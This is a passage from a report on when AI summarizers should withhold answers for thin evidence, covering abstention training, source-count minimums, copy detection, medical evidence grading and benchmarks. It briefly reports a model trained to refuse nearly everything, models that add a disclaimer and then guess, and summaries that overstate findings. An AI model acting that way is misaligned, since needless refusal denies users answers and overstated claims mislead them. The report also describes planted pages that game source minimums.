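The rewards had the expected effects. With ARENA, the model answered well but seldom recognized a gap, since it got no reward for doing so. With Trust-Align, it refused nearly everything on HotpotQA. Only GRACE did well in all four columns, but Zhao and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and adapted their prompts, which may have disadvantaged those methods.

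The gains over the untrained model are uneven. On QASPER, GRACE recognized many more gaps but gave slightly fewer correct answers. On HotpotQA, it raised overall accuracy only from 77.8% to 81.2%, and a version trained on QASPER scored 78.0%, almost the same as the untrained model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the untrained model recognized 89.2% of the gaps on HotpotQA but answered only 27.4% of the other questions correctly. After GRACE training, it answered 88.9% of those questions correctly but recognized only 44.6% of the gaps. The same reward can therefore make a model refuse less often, which is an improvement only if wrong answers do little harm.

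Rewarding a model for its quotations seems to improve them. When Zhao and colleagues gave points only for answers that matched exactly, the quoted evidence matched the marked sentences much less closely (21.8 out of 100, compared with 70.4), though the answers were about as accurate. A system trained on answers alone can therefore score just as well on a test of its answers while giving users much worse evidence to check.

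GRACE's training needs questions with marked evidence, which are expensive to produce, and Zhao and colleagues tested only small models, with one run each. The scoring also counts a response as a success if it warns that the sources are insufficient and then guesses anyway. In the treasurer case, such a response could follow a disclaimer with an accusation of theft, so a developer should remove the guess before a user sees it.

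The reward also doesn't depend on whether a source is right, so a model would earn full points for quoting Germain's page if that page were marked as the evidence.

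## Does a minimum number of sources work?

The checks described so far require a model or a program to read the sources well. A simpler rule is to write no summary if there are fewer than a fixed number of sources. Several companies do this for customer reviews, where it makes sense. It works less well for news and other factual claims, because ten pages may all repeat a single report.

### Minimums for customer reviews

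Companies that collect customer reviews publish the clearest rules. Before they show an AI summary, they require at least:

- 5 published text reviews, according to Judge.me's *Showing AI review summary in the Reviews Carousel*
- 5 reviews in the past 12 months, according to ResellerRatings' *AI*
- 10 published reviews, at Lipscore
- 25 reviews, according to Hotel Tech Report's *AI Review Summaries*
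- 30 reviews in English, according to Bazaarvoice's *FAQs*
- 30 published reviews and an average rating of 4.0 stars or more, in shops that use the Growave app, according to Akhrameev, in *How to use AI Review summaries*
- 50 reviews of at least 50 characters and three words each, according to Emplifi's *AI Reviews Summaries*

The highest minimum is ten times the lowest. Bazaarvoice says its minimum ensures a breadth of feedback, and Emplifi wants to avoid giving too much weight to unusual opinions. Neither gives a calculation, but a simple one supports them. If a fault affects one buyer in ten and every affected reviewer mentions it, the chance that no review mentions it is 59% with 5 reviews, 35% with 10, 4% with 30 and 0.5% with 50. A summary of 5 reviews would therefore usually miss a fault that a summary of 30 could include.

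A minimum number of reviews works because each reviewer has tried the product separately. To keep this true, Growave leaves out reviews that a product shares with others in its group, since a complaint about one model may not apply to another. Lipscore includes reviews syndicated from other accounts, which is reasonable if they come from different customers who bought the same product.

Growave's rating requirement is unrelated to the amount of evidence. A product with 500 reviews and an average of 3.5 stars gets no summary, although shoppers might especially need one. As with Google's missing overviews, shoppers can't tell whether the summary is missing because the product has too few reviews or because its rating is too low.

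Companies also differ on what to do when reviews disappear. Growave keeps an old summary without updating it while 25 to 29 reviews remain, and removes it at 24. This buffer prevents a summary from disappearing and reappearing each time one review comes or goes. Emplifi leaves an existing summary up even when the count falls below 50. If a shop deletes 40 fake reviews, a summary based on them could stay.

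Larger companies tend to be vaguer. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* says that apps with "enough reviews" will get summaries, but gives no number. Tripadvisor's 2023 announcement, *Tripadvisor Launches AI-Powered Hotel Review Summaries* (Hospitality Net), mentions "a threshold number" of English reviews in the past 12 months. Amazon apparently has no minimum for its review highlights. When Seller_pvItnYoyxDOsZ asked on Amazon's forum, in *Appearance of Feature Ratings on a Listing with 8 Reviews*, whether it was normal to see ratings of a product's features so early, a staff member replied that there was no minimum or maximum.

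A summary can draw on enough reviews and still be unfair. The British consumer organization Which? found that Tripadvisor's summary of a resort in Cape Verde praised its rooms and restaurants and described its cleanliness as "spotless". Which? reported that between December 2025 and April 2026, guests had posted 32 one- and two-star reviews of the resort, 14 of which said that someone in their party had fallen seriously ill with a form of food poisoning. Those 32 reviews alone would meet Bazaarvoice's minimum. Tripadvisor told PhocusWire that it "fundamentally disagrees" with the criticism, and that its summaries draw on both positive and negative reviews and link to them. But a guest who reads only the summary learns nothing about the illnesses. A minimum number of reviews can't prevent this, because the summary omitted evidence that was already available.

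### Minimums for research papers

Consensus, a search engine for scientific papers, has a meter that shows what share of papers answer a question with yes, no or something in between. Singapore Management University's library says the meter can appear when Consensus finds "enough relevant papers", but does not say how many that is. *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* (Tay, 2025) gives only upper limits of 10, 20 or 50 papers per summary, depending on the search mode. Tay, a librarian, also asked a question on which no literature existed, and Consensus correctly refused to answer.

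Tay objects that the meter counts papers as votes and ignores the size of the studies and of the effects they found. In one example, the meter showed 41% "yes" and 24% "no" on whether chess lessons improve children's school results, but none of the "yes" papers used one of the stronger study designs. More papers of the same kind would have made the meter look more authoritative without improving the answer.

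The number of papers in an answer also depends on the tool. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Academic Research* (Apata, Kwok and Lee, 2025) describes a test in which librarians in Hong Kong asked several tools whether sleeping less leads to weight gain. Consensus and Scite cited about ten studies, Scopus AI five to eight, and Elicit four. A minimum of five would have blocked Elicit's answer, even though the other tools found more studies.

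Some research tools require a fixed minimum number of sources. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) built ProClaim to check scientific claims, and describe it in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* ProClaim treats evidence from fewer than three papers as insufficient and keeps searching. It drops this requirement in the last round, when it can't search further, but it can still answer "uncertain".

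Ai and colleagues also found that the choice of papers can matter more than their number. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge 406 claims from molecular biology, such as that one protein activates another, and compared its verdicts with expert databases. The model agreed with the databases on 60.3% of the claims when given one abstract chosen by an expert, but on only 52.2% when given five abstracts from an ordinary search. A minimum of five sources would have blocked the better set of answers. In both tests, the model too often treated a lack of support as proof that a claim was false, so a shortage of good evidence led to wrong verdicts as well as uncertain ones.

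### Minimums for news stories

FeedBagel, a news aggregator, groups articles into a single story only when at least three publishers have covered it. Its developers dismiss two similar articles as a coincidence. The rule determines how stories appear on the page, and the developers don't present it as a test for AI summaries.

PulseAugur, which covers AI news, has a similar minimum, but applies it to labels rather than summaries. Valentine explains in *How AI news clustering works* that a story needs at least three sources before PulseAugur will label it a major model release or a research result. A language model writes the summary as soon as the first article arrives. For example, PulseAugur's *Consensus.app streamlines research discovery with AI summaries* has a note that it comes from one source, which was a post on the social network Mastodon. The note is honest and more useful than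 no note, but the minimum doesn't stop thin summaries from appearing.

According to Ground News' *How We're Using AI to Help You See the Full Story*, its Frames feature takes articles from two outlets on the left, two in the center and two on the right for each story, though this depends on the coverage. This political variety helps readers compare how outlets present a story, but all six could still have taken the facts from the same news agency. The help page for Kagi News, which publishes AI summaries once a day, gives no minimum number of sources.

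### Wikipedia and the two-source rule

Wikipedia editors face a similar problem when they decide whether a subject has enough coverage to deserve its own article. The general notability guideline requires significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the subject. Editors generally expect more than one source, but the guideline sets no fixed number because sources vary in depth and quality. Several newspapers that run the same agency story normally count as one source.

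The guideline applies to whole subjects, so an article that passes may still contain a false sentence. A small-town treasurer would probably fail it even if a single fact about her departure were well documented.

The newsroom two-source rule applies to single claims. During the Watergate scandal, the Washington Post would not print a specific allegation of probable crime unless two sources confirmed it, according to Carl Bernstein and Bob Woodward's *All the President's Men* (1974). A summarizer that used this rule would count support separately for each claim, so four pages about a treasurer wouldn't be enough to include an accusation against the treasurer unless two of them supported it.

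The rule didn't prevent every mistake. In October 1972 the reporters wrote that a campaign official had told a grand jury that the White House chief of staff controlled a secret fund. They believed they had several confirmations, but the official had not told the grand jury this, because nobody had asked. For one confirmation, Bernstein told a lawyer that he would count to ten and that the lawyer should hang up before then if the story was wrong, but the lawyer misunderstood. The reporters had enough sources but misread what they confirmed, and an automated summarizer can easily do the same.

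### What each extra source adds

Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and a report of it is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each independent report then multiplies the odds by 5.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| Two independent reports | 25 to 9 | 74% |
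| Three independent reports | 125 to 9 | 93% |
| Ten copies of one report | 5 to 9 | 36% |

The copies don't change the odds because a website that reprints without checking would have reprinted the report whether it was true or false. A system that mistook the ten copies for independent reports would multiply the odds by 5 for each one and put the probability above 99.999%.

The calculation also shows how many reports a summarizer needs. If the refusal rule calls for 90% certainty, three independent reports are enough here and two are not. In general, the smallest adequate number *k* satisfies

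*k* ≥ ln(target odds / starting odds) / ln *m*

where *m* is the factor by which each report multiplies the odds. For a target of 90%, the target odds are 9 to 1, so *k* must be at least ln 81 / ln 5, or about 2.7. If the claim is more surprising and starts at 1%, three reports raise it only to 56%, and the system needs five.

No fixed minimum is right for every claim, because the number of sources needed depends on how likely the claim was to begin with, how good the sources are and how much harm an error would do. If the sources are poor enough, no number of them is sufficient. A website that prints every rumour it receives is as likely to report a false rumour as a true one, so a claim that starts with a 10% chance of being true still has a 10% chance after a hundred such websites report it.

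### Sources that partly depend on one another

Many sources fall between independent reports and plain copies. A newspaper may take most of a story from a news agency and add one telephone call of its own. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. If they interview ten people from one household, they learn less about the country than they would from ten strangers, because members of a household resemble one another. The effective number of interviews is

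*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the actual number and *ρ* is the correlation between any two answers. With ten sources and *ρ* = 0.8, the result is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Adding more sources hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 1.25 here. Even a thousand such pages would be worth less than two independent ones.

The formula comes from survey sampling, where it describes the precision of an average. It fits star ratings fairly well, but whether the council dismissed its treasurer isn't an average, and nobody can measure *ρ* for a handful of web pages. A developer should use the formula as an illustration and not put 1.2 into the Bayesian calculation as if it were a real count.

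### Detecting copies

Exact and nearly exact copies are easy to find. A program can break each text into short overlapping runs of words and measure how many runs two texts share. This would catch the two reprints in the treasurer case.

PulseAugur runs four tests in order. It checks whether two links lead to the same original address, compares runs of words in the headlines, repeats this with translated headlines, and compares the embeddings of the headlines and opening paragraphs. The last three tests find articles about the same event, which is useful for grouping them, but they can't tell whether two reporters both attended a meeting or one paraphrased the other.

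PulseAugur estimates how many sources confirm a story by counting publishers. Three titles owned by the media company Hearst count as one source if they republish the same agency story. That is better than counting pages, but three newspapers with different owners would apparently count as three sources even if they all ran the same agency story.

In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava proposed a way to detect copying without relying on wording. They reasoned that shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct facts. Two careful sources will agree on the truth because there is only one right answer, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

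To see how much stronger, suppose each of two sites gets 20% of its facts wrong, each fact has ten equally likely wrong versions, and a copier takes 80% of its facts from the other site. Their model then gives:

| What the two sites report | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct fact | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| The same wrong fact | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
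| Different facts | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is as strong a sign of copying as about 20 shared correct facts. If two websites misspell the treasurer's name the same way, the system should treat them as probably having a common source, even if the rest of their wording differs.

Finding which sources copy depends on knowing which facts are wrong, and vice versa. Dong and colleagues solve this with a program that estimates which facts are true, estimates which sources copy from which, gives copied facts less weight, and repeats these steps until the results stabilize.

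A second paper from the same year, *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, added timing, because a site that regularly changes its facts soon after another site does is probably copying it. In later work, published in 2010, Dong and others tried to tell whether one site had copied another directly or both had copied a third. That distinction usually doesn't matter for a summarizer, because there is only one origin either way.

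These methods suit sites that publish many comparable facts, such as bookshops that list thousands of books and their authors. A single news story gives the program much less to compare, though it could use two sites' past stories to learn whether they tend to share mistakes. Comparing texts won't reveal that two reporters separately interviewed the same anonymous person. To discover that, the program has to check what source each article gives for the claim.

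### Counting in the treasurer case

The number of sources about the treasurer depends on what the system counts:

| What the system counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 4 |
| Pages about the right town | 3 |
| Pages that accuse her of theft | 2 |
| Separate origins of the accusation | 1 |
| Pages that give the council's reason | 0 |

A three-page minimum would let the system write a summary even after it removed the story about the other town. A two-source rule that counted websites would let it repeat the accusation. To prevent that, the rule would have to count the original sources of the claim instead. None of these rules would justify giving theft as the council's reason.

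### When one source is enough

Suppose the search finds the council's minutes, which record that the treasurer retired and that the council thanked her. The minutes are a single source from the body the question is about. They wouldn't help her qualify for a Wikipedia article, because they aren't independent of the council. But they are the best possible evidence of the reason the council gave, so a summarizer shouldn't refuse for lack of a second source.

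The same applies to a court judgment as evidence of what the court decided, or to a statistics office's figure for last month's inflation. A genuine record might be a thousand times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. In the Bayesian example, one such record would raise the probability from 10% to about 99%. Fifty newspaper articles about the judgment would add little, since they all depend on it.

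A record is authoritative only on certain points. If a council's minutes record a retirement, they show the reason the council gave for the departure, but the council may have had another. A summarizer should therefore write that the council recorded a retirement, without claiming that nothing else happened.

News organizations make a similar exception. The Associated Press, an American news agency, ordinarily requires more than one source when the sources are anonymous. In rare cases it accepts a single source who is in a position of authority and gives information so detailed that its accuracy isn't in doubt.

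### Breaking news

On November 15, 2022, the Associated Press cited one anonymous American intelligence official in reporting that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland and killed two people. News sites around the world carried the report. The agency corrected it the next day, because the missile had most likely come from Ukrainian air defences.

Coverage that evening would easily have met a minimum of three publishers, or even twenty. In breaking news, publishers can copy a claim in minutes but need hours or days to check it, so the number of pages grows fastest when the evidence is weakest. Page counts are therefore most misleading in the first hours, when users most want a summary.

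An automated aggregator can make this worse. PulseAugur publishes a new story within about two to four minutes of finding the first article, which leaves other outlets little time to check it. Its language model rewrites the summary when the number of articles doubles. If the new articles are all copies, the summary gets longer and looks better sourced, but the evidence hasn't changed.

### Waiting instead of refusing

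The summarizer could also wait for a second source. The Associated Press tells its journalists to hold a story based on an anonymous source while they look for another source. A search engine could similarly show only links for the first few hours, then write a summary once a second independent source had confirmed the main claim.

Kagi News updates once a day, at around noon UTC, which Kagi presents as a natural end to the day's reading. The delay also gives reporters time to correct early mistakes, but how much time depends on when a report appears. They have almost 24 hours to correct a false report published just after noon, while one published at 11:30 could be in the summary half an hour later.

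A fixed delay therefore has the same weakness as a fixed number of pages. After six hours there may be 200 copies of the same report and still no confirmation. Waiting for a particular event would be better, such as a police statement or a report from a second outlet that has spoken to its own witnesses.

Waiting helps only if more evidence is likely to come. The council may publish its minutes in a few weeks, so a summarizer could tell the user that no reason is available yet. If nobody recorded the reason, a plain refusal would be more honest, because the user would be waiting for nothing. Waiting can also be dangerous. If a fire service orders people to leave a valley, the summarizer should pass on the order at once and name the fire service, because a second source may come too late.

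### How planted pages defeat a minimum

Anyone who knows the minimum can meet it by publishing the same claim on enough websites. Thomas Germain's false hot dog ranking took him about 20 minutes to publish, so three such pages on three websites would take about an hour. The Pravda network has about 150 sites. If a system counts each web address as a separate publisher, the network can meet any minimum that a developer is likely to choose.

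Fake reviews can defeat the minimums for review summaries in the same way. The owner of a new shop needs only five favourable reviews to get an AI summary of the shop from Judge.me, and a few friends could write them in an evening. A minimum of 50 is harder to fake, but it also denies summaries to honest shops with few sales.

Copy detection helps against careless manipulators, but a language model can write the same false claim in 20 ways, with different details in each, so that the pages share neither wording nor incidental mistakes. A stronger defence is to count only sources with a record that is hard to fake, such as newspapers that have published for years and correct their errors. That makes planted pages much less useful, but it also excludes new local websites, which may be the only sources covering a small-town council.

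### Why counts are still useful

Checking for a minimum number of sources takes little computation. Emplifi does this before it sends any reviews to a language model, so it uses almost no computation on a product with too few reviews.

An outsider can also check a count. If Emplifi shows a new summary for a product with 12 reviews, anyone who can see the reviews knows that something has gone wrong. Outsiders can't check Google's "high confidence" standard this way. The Munich court could also establish by counting that none of the linked pages connected the two companies.

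A language model can't override a minimum number of sources that ordinary software enforces. If there are too few sources, the software doesn't call the model, so the model can't make up material to fill the gap.

The last advantage weakens when the system counts origins, because a language model may have to judge whether two articles are independent. A developer could have the model list the origin of each claim and have ordinary software apply the minimum to the list. The model could still list one anonymous accuser twice, but a reviewer could find the mistake in the list and correct it.

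A minimum number of sources works best as a reason to refuse, and meeting it should never be enough to justify a summary. If no source supports a claim, the system should leave it out. If an accusation of crime traces back to a single anonymous source, the system shouldn't repeat it as fact. Beyond those simple cases, a developer has to consider what the sources are and where their information comes from.

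## When is a scientific literature too small to synthesize?

Medical reviewers don't use a fixed minimum number of studies. Depending on what they find, they may publish a review that includes no studies, rate how certain the evidence is, or conclude that the evidence can't settle the question.

### Reviews that found no studies

Before searching, Cochrane reviewers decide what kinds of study they will accept. Sometimes no study qualifies, and they publish that result as an "empty review". *Empty Reviews* (Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues, 2012) counted 376 of these among the 4,320 reviews in Cochrane's database in August 2010, or 8.7%. The share was 26.9% in the group that covers cystic fibrosis and genetic disorders, and zero in the group that covers back problems.

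Empty reviews seem to be rarer elsewhere. *Nature and reporting characteristics of UK health technology assessment systematic reviews* found that, in a sample from 2014, 7% of Cochrane reviews (three), 7% of British health technology assessments (two) and 1% of other reviews (four) were empty. *Publication Dynamics Where Evidence Is Missing* found only 15 empty reviews in nursing, all from the past ten years, and suggests that journals may still be reluctant to publish them.

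Yaffe and colleagues suggest that a review may be empty because the subject is very new, the question is very specific, or no existing study meets the reviewers' strict standards. An empty review therefore doesn't always mean a data void. On average, the reviewers had found and excluded 9.6 studies, and one review had excluded 124. Only 23.4% of the empty reviews listed no excluded, ongoing or unassessed studies. In the rest, reviewers had usually found studies on the topic that didn't meet their criteria.

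Researchers disagree about what to do with the excluded studies. Lang and colleagues argued in 2007 that reviewers should describe what those studies observed, so that readers learn more than that nothing was eligible. Green and colleagues replied that conclusions based on studies that fail a review's own criteria are more likely to be biased and could mislead readers. Schlosser and Sigafoos agreed with Green in an editorial.

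A summarizer could meet both concerns by listing the excluded studies and their faults without drawing a conclusion about the treatment. But it shouldn't say that better evidence is coming. Fewer than one in ten of the empty reviews listed an ongoing study, and 28 of them were at least ten years old.

### Rating the certainty of the evidence

When reviewers do find studies, many of them rate the evidence with a system called GRADE. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, give its four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, so the evidence on one drug could be of high certainty for pain and very low certainty for a rare side effect. They consider five possible faults:

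- Risk of bias: the studies had flaws, such as many patients dropping out.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree with one another.
- Indirectness: the studies tested different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
- Imprecision: the studies had too few patients to give a reasonably exact estimate.
- Publication bias: researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished.

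GRADE does not include the number of studies among its reasons for lowering the certainty of evidence. Evidence from two small trials will usually be rated down for imprecision, but evidence from one very large trial may not be, and evidence from ten badly run trials can still be rated "very low". In the treasurer case, the fourth page is indirect evidence because it concerns another town.

GRADE has no rule for when reviewers should withhold an estimate. They can publish one with very low certainty as long as they label it as such. A developer who adopts GRADE for a summarizer would therefore still have to decide which certainty ratings call for a refusal.

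### When a panel declines to recommend

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) advises American doctors on services such as screening tests. It grades most services from A to D, but issues an "I statement" when the evidence is insufficient. According to USPSTF's *Grade Definitions*, this means the evidence is "lacking, of poor quality, or conflicting" and the panel can't determine the balance of benefits and harms.

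A D grade requires "moderate or high certainty" that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good, and the advice to doctors is to discourage the service. With an I statement, the only advice is that patients who are offered the service should understand the uncertainty. A summarizer that reported both as "not recommended" would present a lack of knowledge as a warning.

The panel can also give different answers for different groups. The National Academies' *Closing Evidence Gaps in Clinical Prevention* (2022) lists the panel's 2021 decisions on chlamydia screening. The panel gave screening a B for sexually active women aged 24 and younger and for older women at increased risk, but issued an I statement for men. If a user asks whether people should get screened for chlamydia, a summarizer should give the recommendation for women and say that the evidence for men is insufficient,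 rather than refuse the whole question.

### Why a few studies give an unstable average

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one average. The number of studies reviewers need depends on what they want to conclude. A meta-analysis by definition takes at least two, as *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* points out. Cochrane's handbook encourages reviewers to estimate the range of effects across studies when they have a reasonable number, such as five or more. It generally advises against meta-regression, which relates the effect to features such as the dose, with fewer than ten studies.

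Even the average effect is unreliable with two or three studies. Reviewers often assume that a treatment's true effect varies from study to study because the patients and doses differ. They have to estimate this variation from the studies themselves. With two studies, they have only one difference to estimate it from, and that difference may be small or large by chance.

A common 95% confidence interval allows for this. It is called the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman interval, after the statisticians who developed it, and takes the form

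average ± *t* × standard error

The standard error estimates how far the average is likely to be from the true one, based on how much the studies differ. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, where *k* is the number of studies. This table shows the interval for an average of 5 and a standard error of 1:

| Studies | *t* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
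| 2 | 12.7 | −7.7 to 17.7 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 0.7 to 9.3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.2 to 7.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 to 7.3 |

Suppose two large trials of equal precision find that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 and 6 points. Both results show a benefit, but the confidence interval for their combined result runs from an increase of 7.7 points to a decrease of 17.7, so reviewers can't rule out that the drug raises blood pressure.

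If a third trial of the same size finds a decrease of 5 points, the average doesn't change, but the interval shrinks to between 2.5 and 7.5. That changes the conclusion from "we can't tell" to "it lowers blood pressure". With two equally precise trials, the interval excludes zero only if their results differ by less than about 16% of their average.

Published reviews sometimes pool too few studies to support a conclusion. *Climatotherapy in marine and dead sea environments for musculoskeletal and rheumatologic conditions* pooled two studies of pain, one on osteoarthritis and one on fibromyalgia. The average effect was −0.47 standard deviations, with an interval from −5.47 to 4.53. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 large, so this interval excludes almost no plausible effect. The review is right that this result doesn't show that the therapy fails, but the result also doesn't show that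 it works.

The interval can also be too narrow. If both blood pressure trials had found a decrease of exactly 5 points, the formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval with no width. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) recommends using a correction that prevents this, especially when the studies differ in precision. When the paper combines three studies of a genetic variant and childhood arthritis, the uncorrected interval excludes zero, suggesting a link, but the corrected interval includes zero.

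Meta-analyses of only two or three studies are common. Röver and colleagues cite two surveys of Cochrane's database in which they made up a majority.

### Why some statisticians pool two studies anyway

An older method, the Wald interval, uses a multiplier of 1.96 no matter how few studies there are. For the trials that found decreases of 4 and 6 points, it gives an interval from 3.0 to 7.0, which looks like a clear benefit. This interval is probably too narrow, because the method treats the estimated variation between studies as if it were exact.

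Even so, Cochrane recommends the Wald interval for exactly two studies, and the wider one for more than two if the estimated variation is above zero. Caution matters most with two studies, but the wider interval then almost never gives a conclusive result, so it can hide treatments that work. In one of the handbook's examples, all three studies found a benefit, yet the wider interval included large harm. Cochrane warns that relying on it there "risks dismissing a potentially effective intervention", and advises reviewers with two or three studies to compare both methods.

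The statistician Gerta Rücker sees nothing wrong in principle with combining two studies, since researchers analyse single ones (*Sample size and continuity correction*, a 2020 mailing-list discussion). Refusing to calculate an average doesn't stop people from forming an impression of one. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* notes that describing very different studies in words can be just as difficult as pooling them, and possibly more subjective.

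That objection applies to automated summarizers, which usually describe studies in words. A sentence like "Studies suggest that the drug lowers blood pressure" also combines results, but it gives no interval to show how uncertain the combined result is.

Cochrane's handbook says that reviewers don't have to do a meta-analysis. If studies point in opposite directions, an average may mislead. Röver and colleagues suggest using outside evidence on how much similar studies usually differ, so that the estimate doesn't depend on two results alone. Most summarizers have no such calculation available. With two or three studies, they would do better to report each one's result and size than to give an overall verdict.

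### "No evidence of an effect" and "evidence of no effect"

When only a few studies have looked for an effect and they can't confirm one, people often report that there is none. Cochrane EPOC's *Results should not be reported as statistically significant or statistically non-significant* (2013), a guide for reviewers of health services, calls this a common mistake and recommends comparing the confidence interval with the smallest effect that would matter.

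Suppose doctors think a blood pressure drug is worth taking only if it lowers pressure by at least 3 points:

| 95% interval for the decrease | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −7.7 to 17.7 | Unknown, since a large benefit and serious harm are both possible |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | No important effect |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | A real effect, but too small to matter |
| 3.5 to 6.5 | An important benefit |

The first two intervals both include zero, so researchers would call both results "not statistically significant". But only the second is evidence that the drug makes no important difference. A summarizer given only the words "not statistically significant" can't distinguish the two results. The check by DeYoung and colleagues described earlier can't either, because it sorts results into significant and not significant.

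The phrase "no evidence" can also mislead readers. Cochrane's *Absence of evidence does not mean evidence of absence*, a card for general readers, lists "There is no evidence to support the treatment" as a warning sign. The sentence could mean that nobody has tested the treatment or that large trials found no benefit. In the treasurer case, the equivalent mistake would be to turn "none of the pages gives the council's reason" into "the council gave no reason".

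In a well-known example, many commentators reported the conclusion of Cochrane's January 2023 review of measures against respiratory viruses as "masks don't work". Scientific American quotes the headline "12 Research Studies Prove Masks Didn't Work". Editor-in-chief Karla Soares-Weiser called this reading inaccurate and misleading in Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023). The review had examined whether promoting mask wearing slows the spread of viruses, and its results were inconclusive.

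The effect of promoting masks can be much smaller than the effect of wearing them. In the most heavily weighted trial of community masks, 42.3% of people in the group encouraged to wear masks did so, compared with 13.3% in the other group. If a mask cut its wearer's risk of infection by 20% and protected nobody else, infections in the first group would be only about 6% lower than in the second. A trial could easily miss a difference that small, even though the masks worked.

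Cochrane apologized for part of the confusion. The review's plain-language summary had said the authors were "uncertain whether wearing masks" helps, which described the question as one about wearing masks. Cochrane asked for a clearer version but had dropped the request by June 2024, after discussions with the authors. Although the original sentence expressed uncertainty, many readers came away with a definite answer.

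### Whether models recognize uncertain evidence

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested whether language models make the same mistake. They turned conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions, a collection they call MedEvidence. Each question asks whether some outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The models received the studies that the reviewers had used, about a third of them in full and the rest as abstracts, so they didn't have to search. They then had to choose one of five answers:

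- Higher
- Lower
- No difference
- Uncertain effect, if the reviewers had analysed the data but couldn't reach a definite conclusion
- Insufficient data, if no study had enough data on that treatment, comparison and outcome

For questions with insufficient data, the researchers supplied studies that had the right treatment but the wrong outcome or comparison. Search engines often return similar passages, which are relevant but not sufficient to answer the question.

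The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. The models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower", and somewhat worse when it was "no difference" or "insufficient data". They did worst on "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference".

One question was how daily testing with continued attendance compares with ten days of isolation for people at school who had been in contact with a Covid case. The only study found similar rates of symptomatic infection under the two rules (ratio 0.96, interval 0.75 to 1.22). DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference".

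The Cochrane reviewers had called the effect uncertain because the interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. The question also covered infections without symptoms, but DeepSeek V3 discussed only symptomatic ones. None of the 24 models gave the reviewers' answer, although the full study was freely available.

Polzak and colleagues tried a more careful prompt that told the models to act as Cochrane authors, describe each study's design and grade its evidence. Accuracy still depended on how certain the evidence was, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy dropped by nearly 20%. Instructions to abstain have helped in other tests, so judging the quality of evidence may be harder for a model than noticing a missing fact.

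DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, supported the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models follow their sources too readily. But they used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide which answer each study supported, so the 92% figure partly measures the model's agreement with itself.

A more serious problem with the scoring is that the researchers filed a conclusion under "no difference" even if the reviewers had written only "no significant difference", which may mean that the reviewers couldn't tell whether there was one. In one case, two studies had conflicting results on whether a drain affects the formation of lymph-filled cysts. The reviewers' pooled analysis found no significant difference, DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", and the benchmark marked it wrong. If the pooled interval was wide,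 the model's answer was the better one.

This affects only some of the questions and doesn't excuse the answer about Covid testing. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models.

MedEvidence leaves out empty reviews, so it doesn't test what a model does when no eligible study exists. The librarian's test of Consensus, which correctly refused, covered only one question. Empty reviews would make a good larger test because experts have already searched for studies on hundreds of questions and found none that qualified. A tester would need to check for newer studies and block the tool from finding the empty review itself. The excluded studies would be the hard part of the test, since the tool could easily build a confident summary from them.

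### Summaries that sound broader than the studies

Even when a model reports a study's result correctly, its wording can hide how little evidence there is. If one small study found that a drug reduced pain in 40 patients, writing "the drug reduces pain" makes the result sound like established knowledge. Microsoft's Copilot similarly described bixonimania as a relatively rare condition on the basis of invented preprints.

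Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of research abstracts and articles from ten models. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

1. The summary drops the quantity, so that "75% of patients improved" becomes "patients improve".
2. It changes the past tense to the present.
3. It turns a finding into advice, such as recommending a therapy that the study only found helpful.

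In one part of the study, the models summarized 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many more of each model's summaries contained one. The second column is for a simple request for a summary, and the third is for a request that also told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
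| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made four of these five models worse. The request may have acted as a prompt for firm statements, but the experiment doesn't show the cause. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

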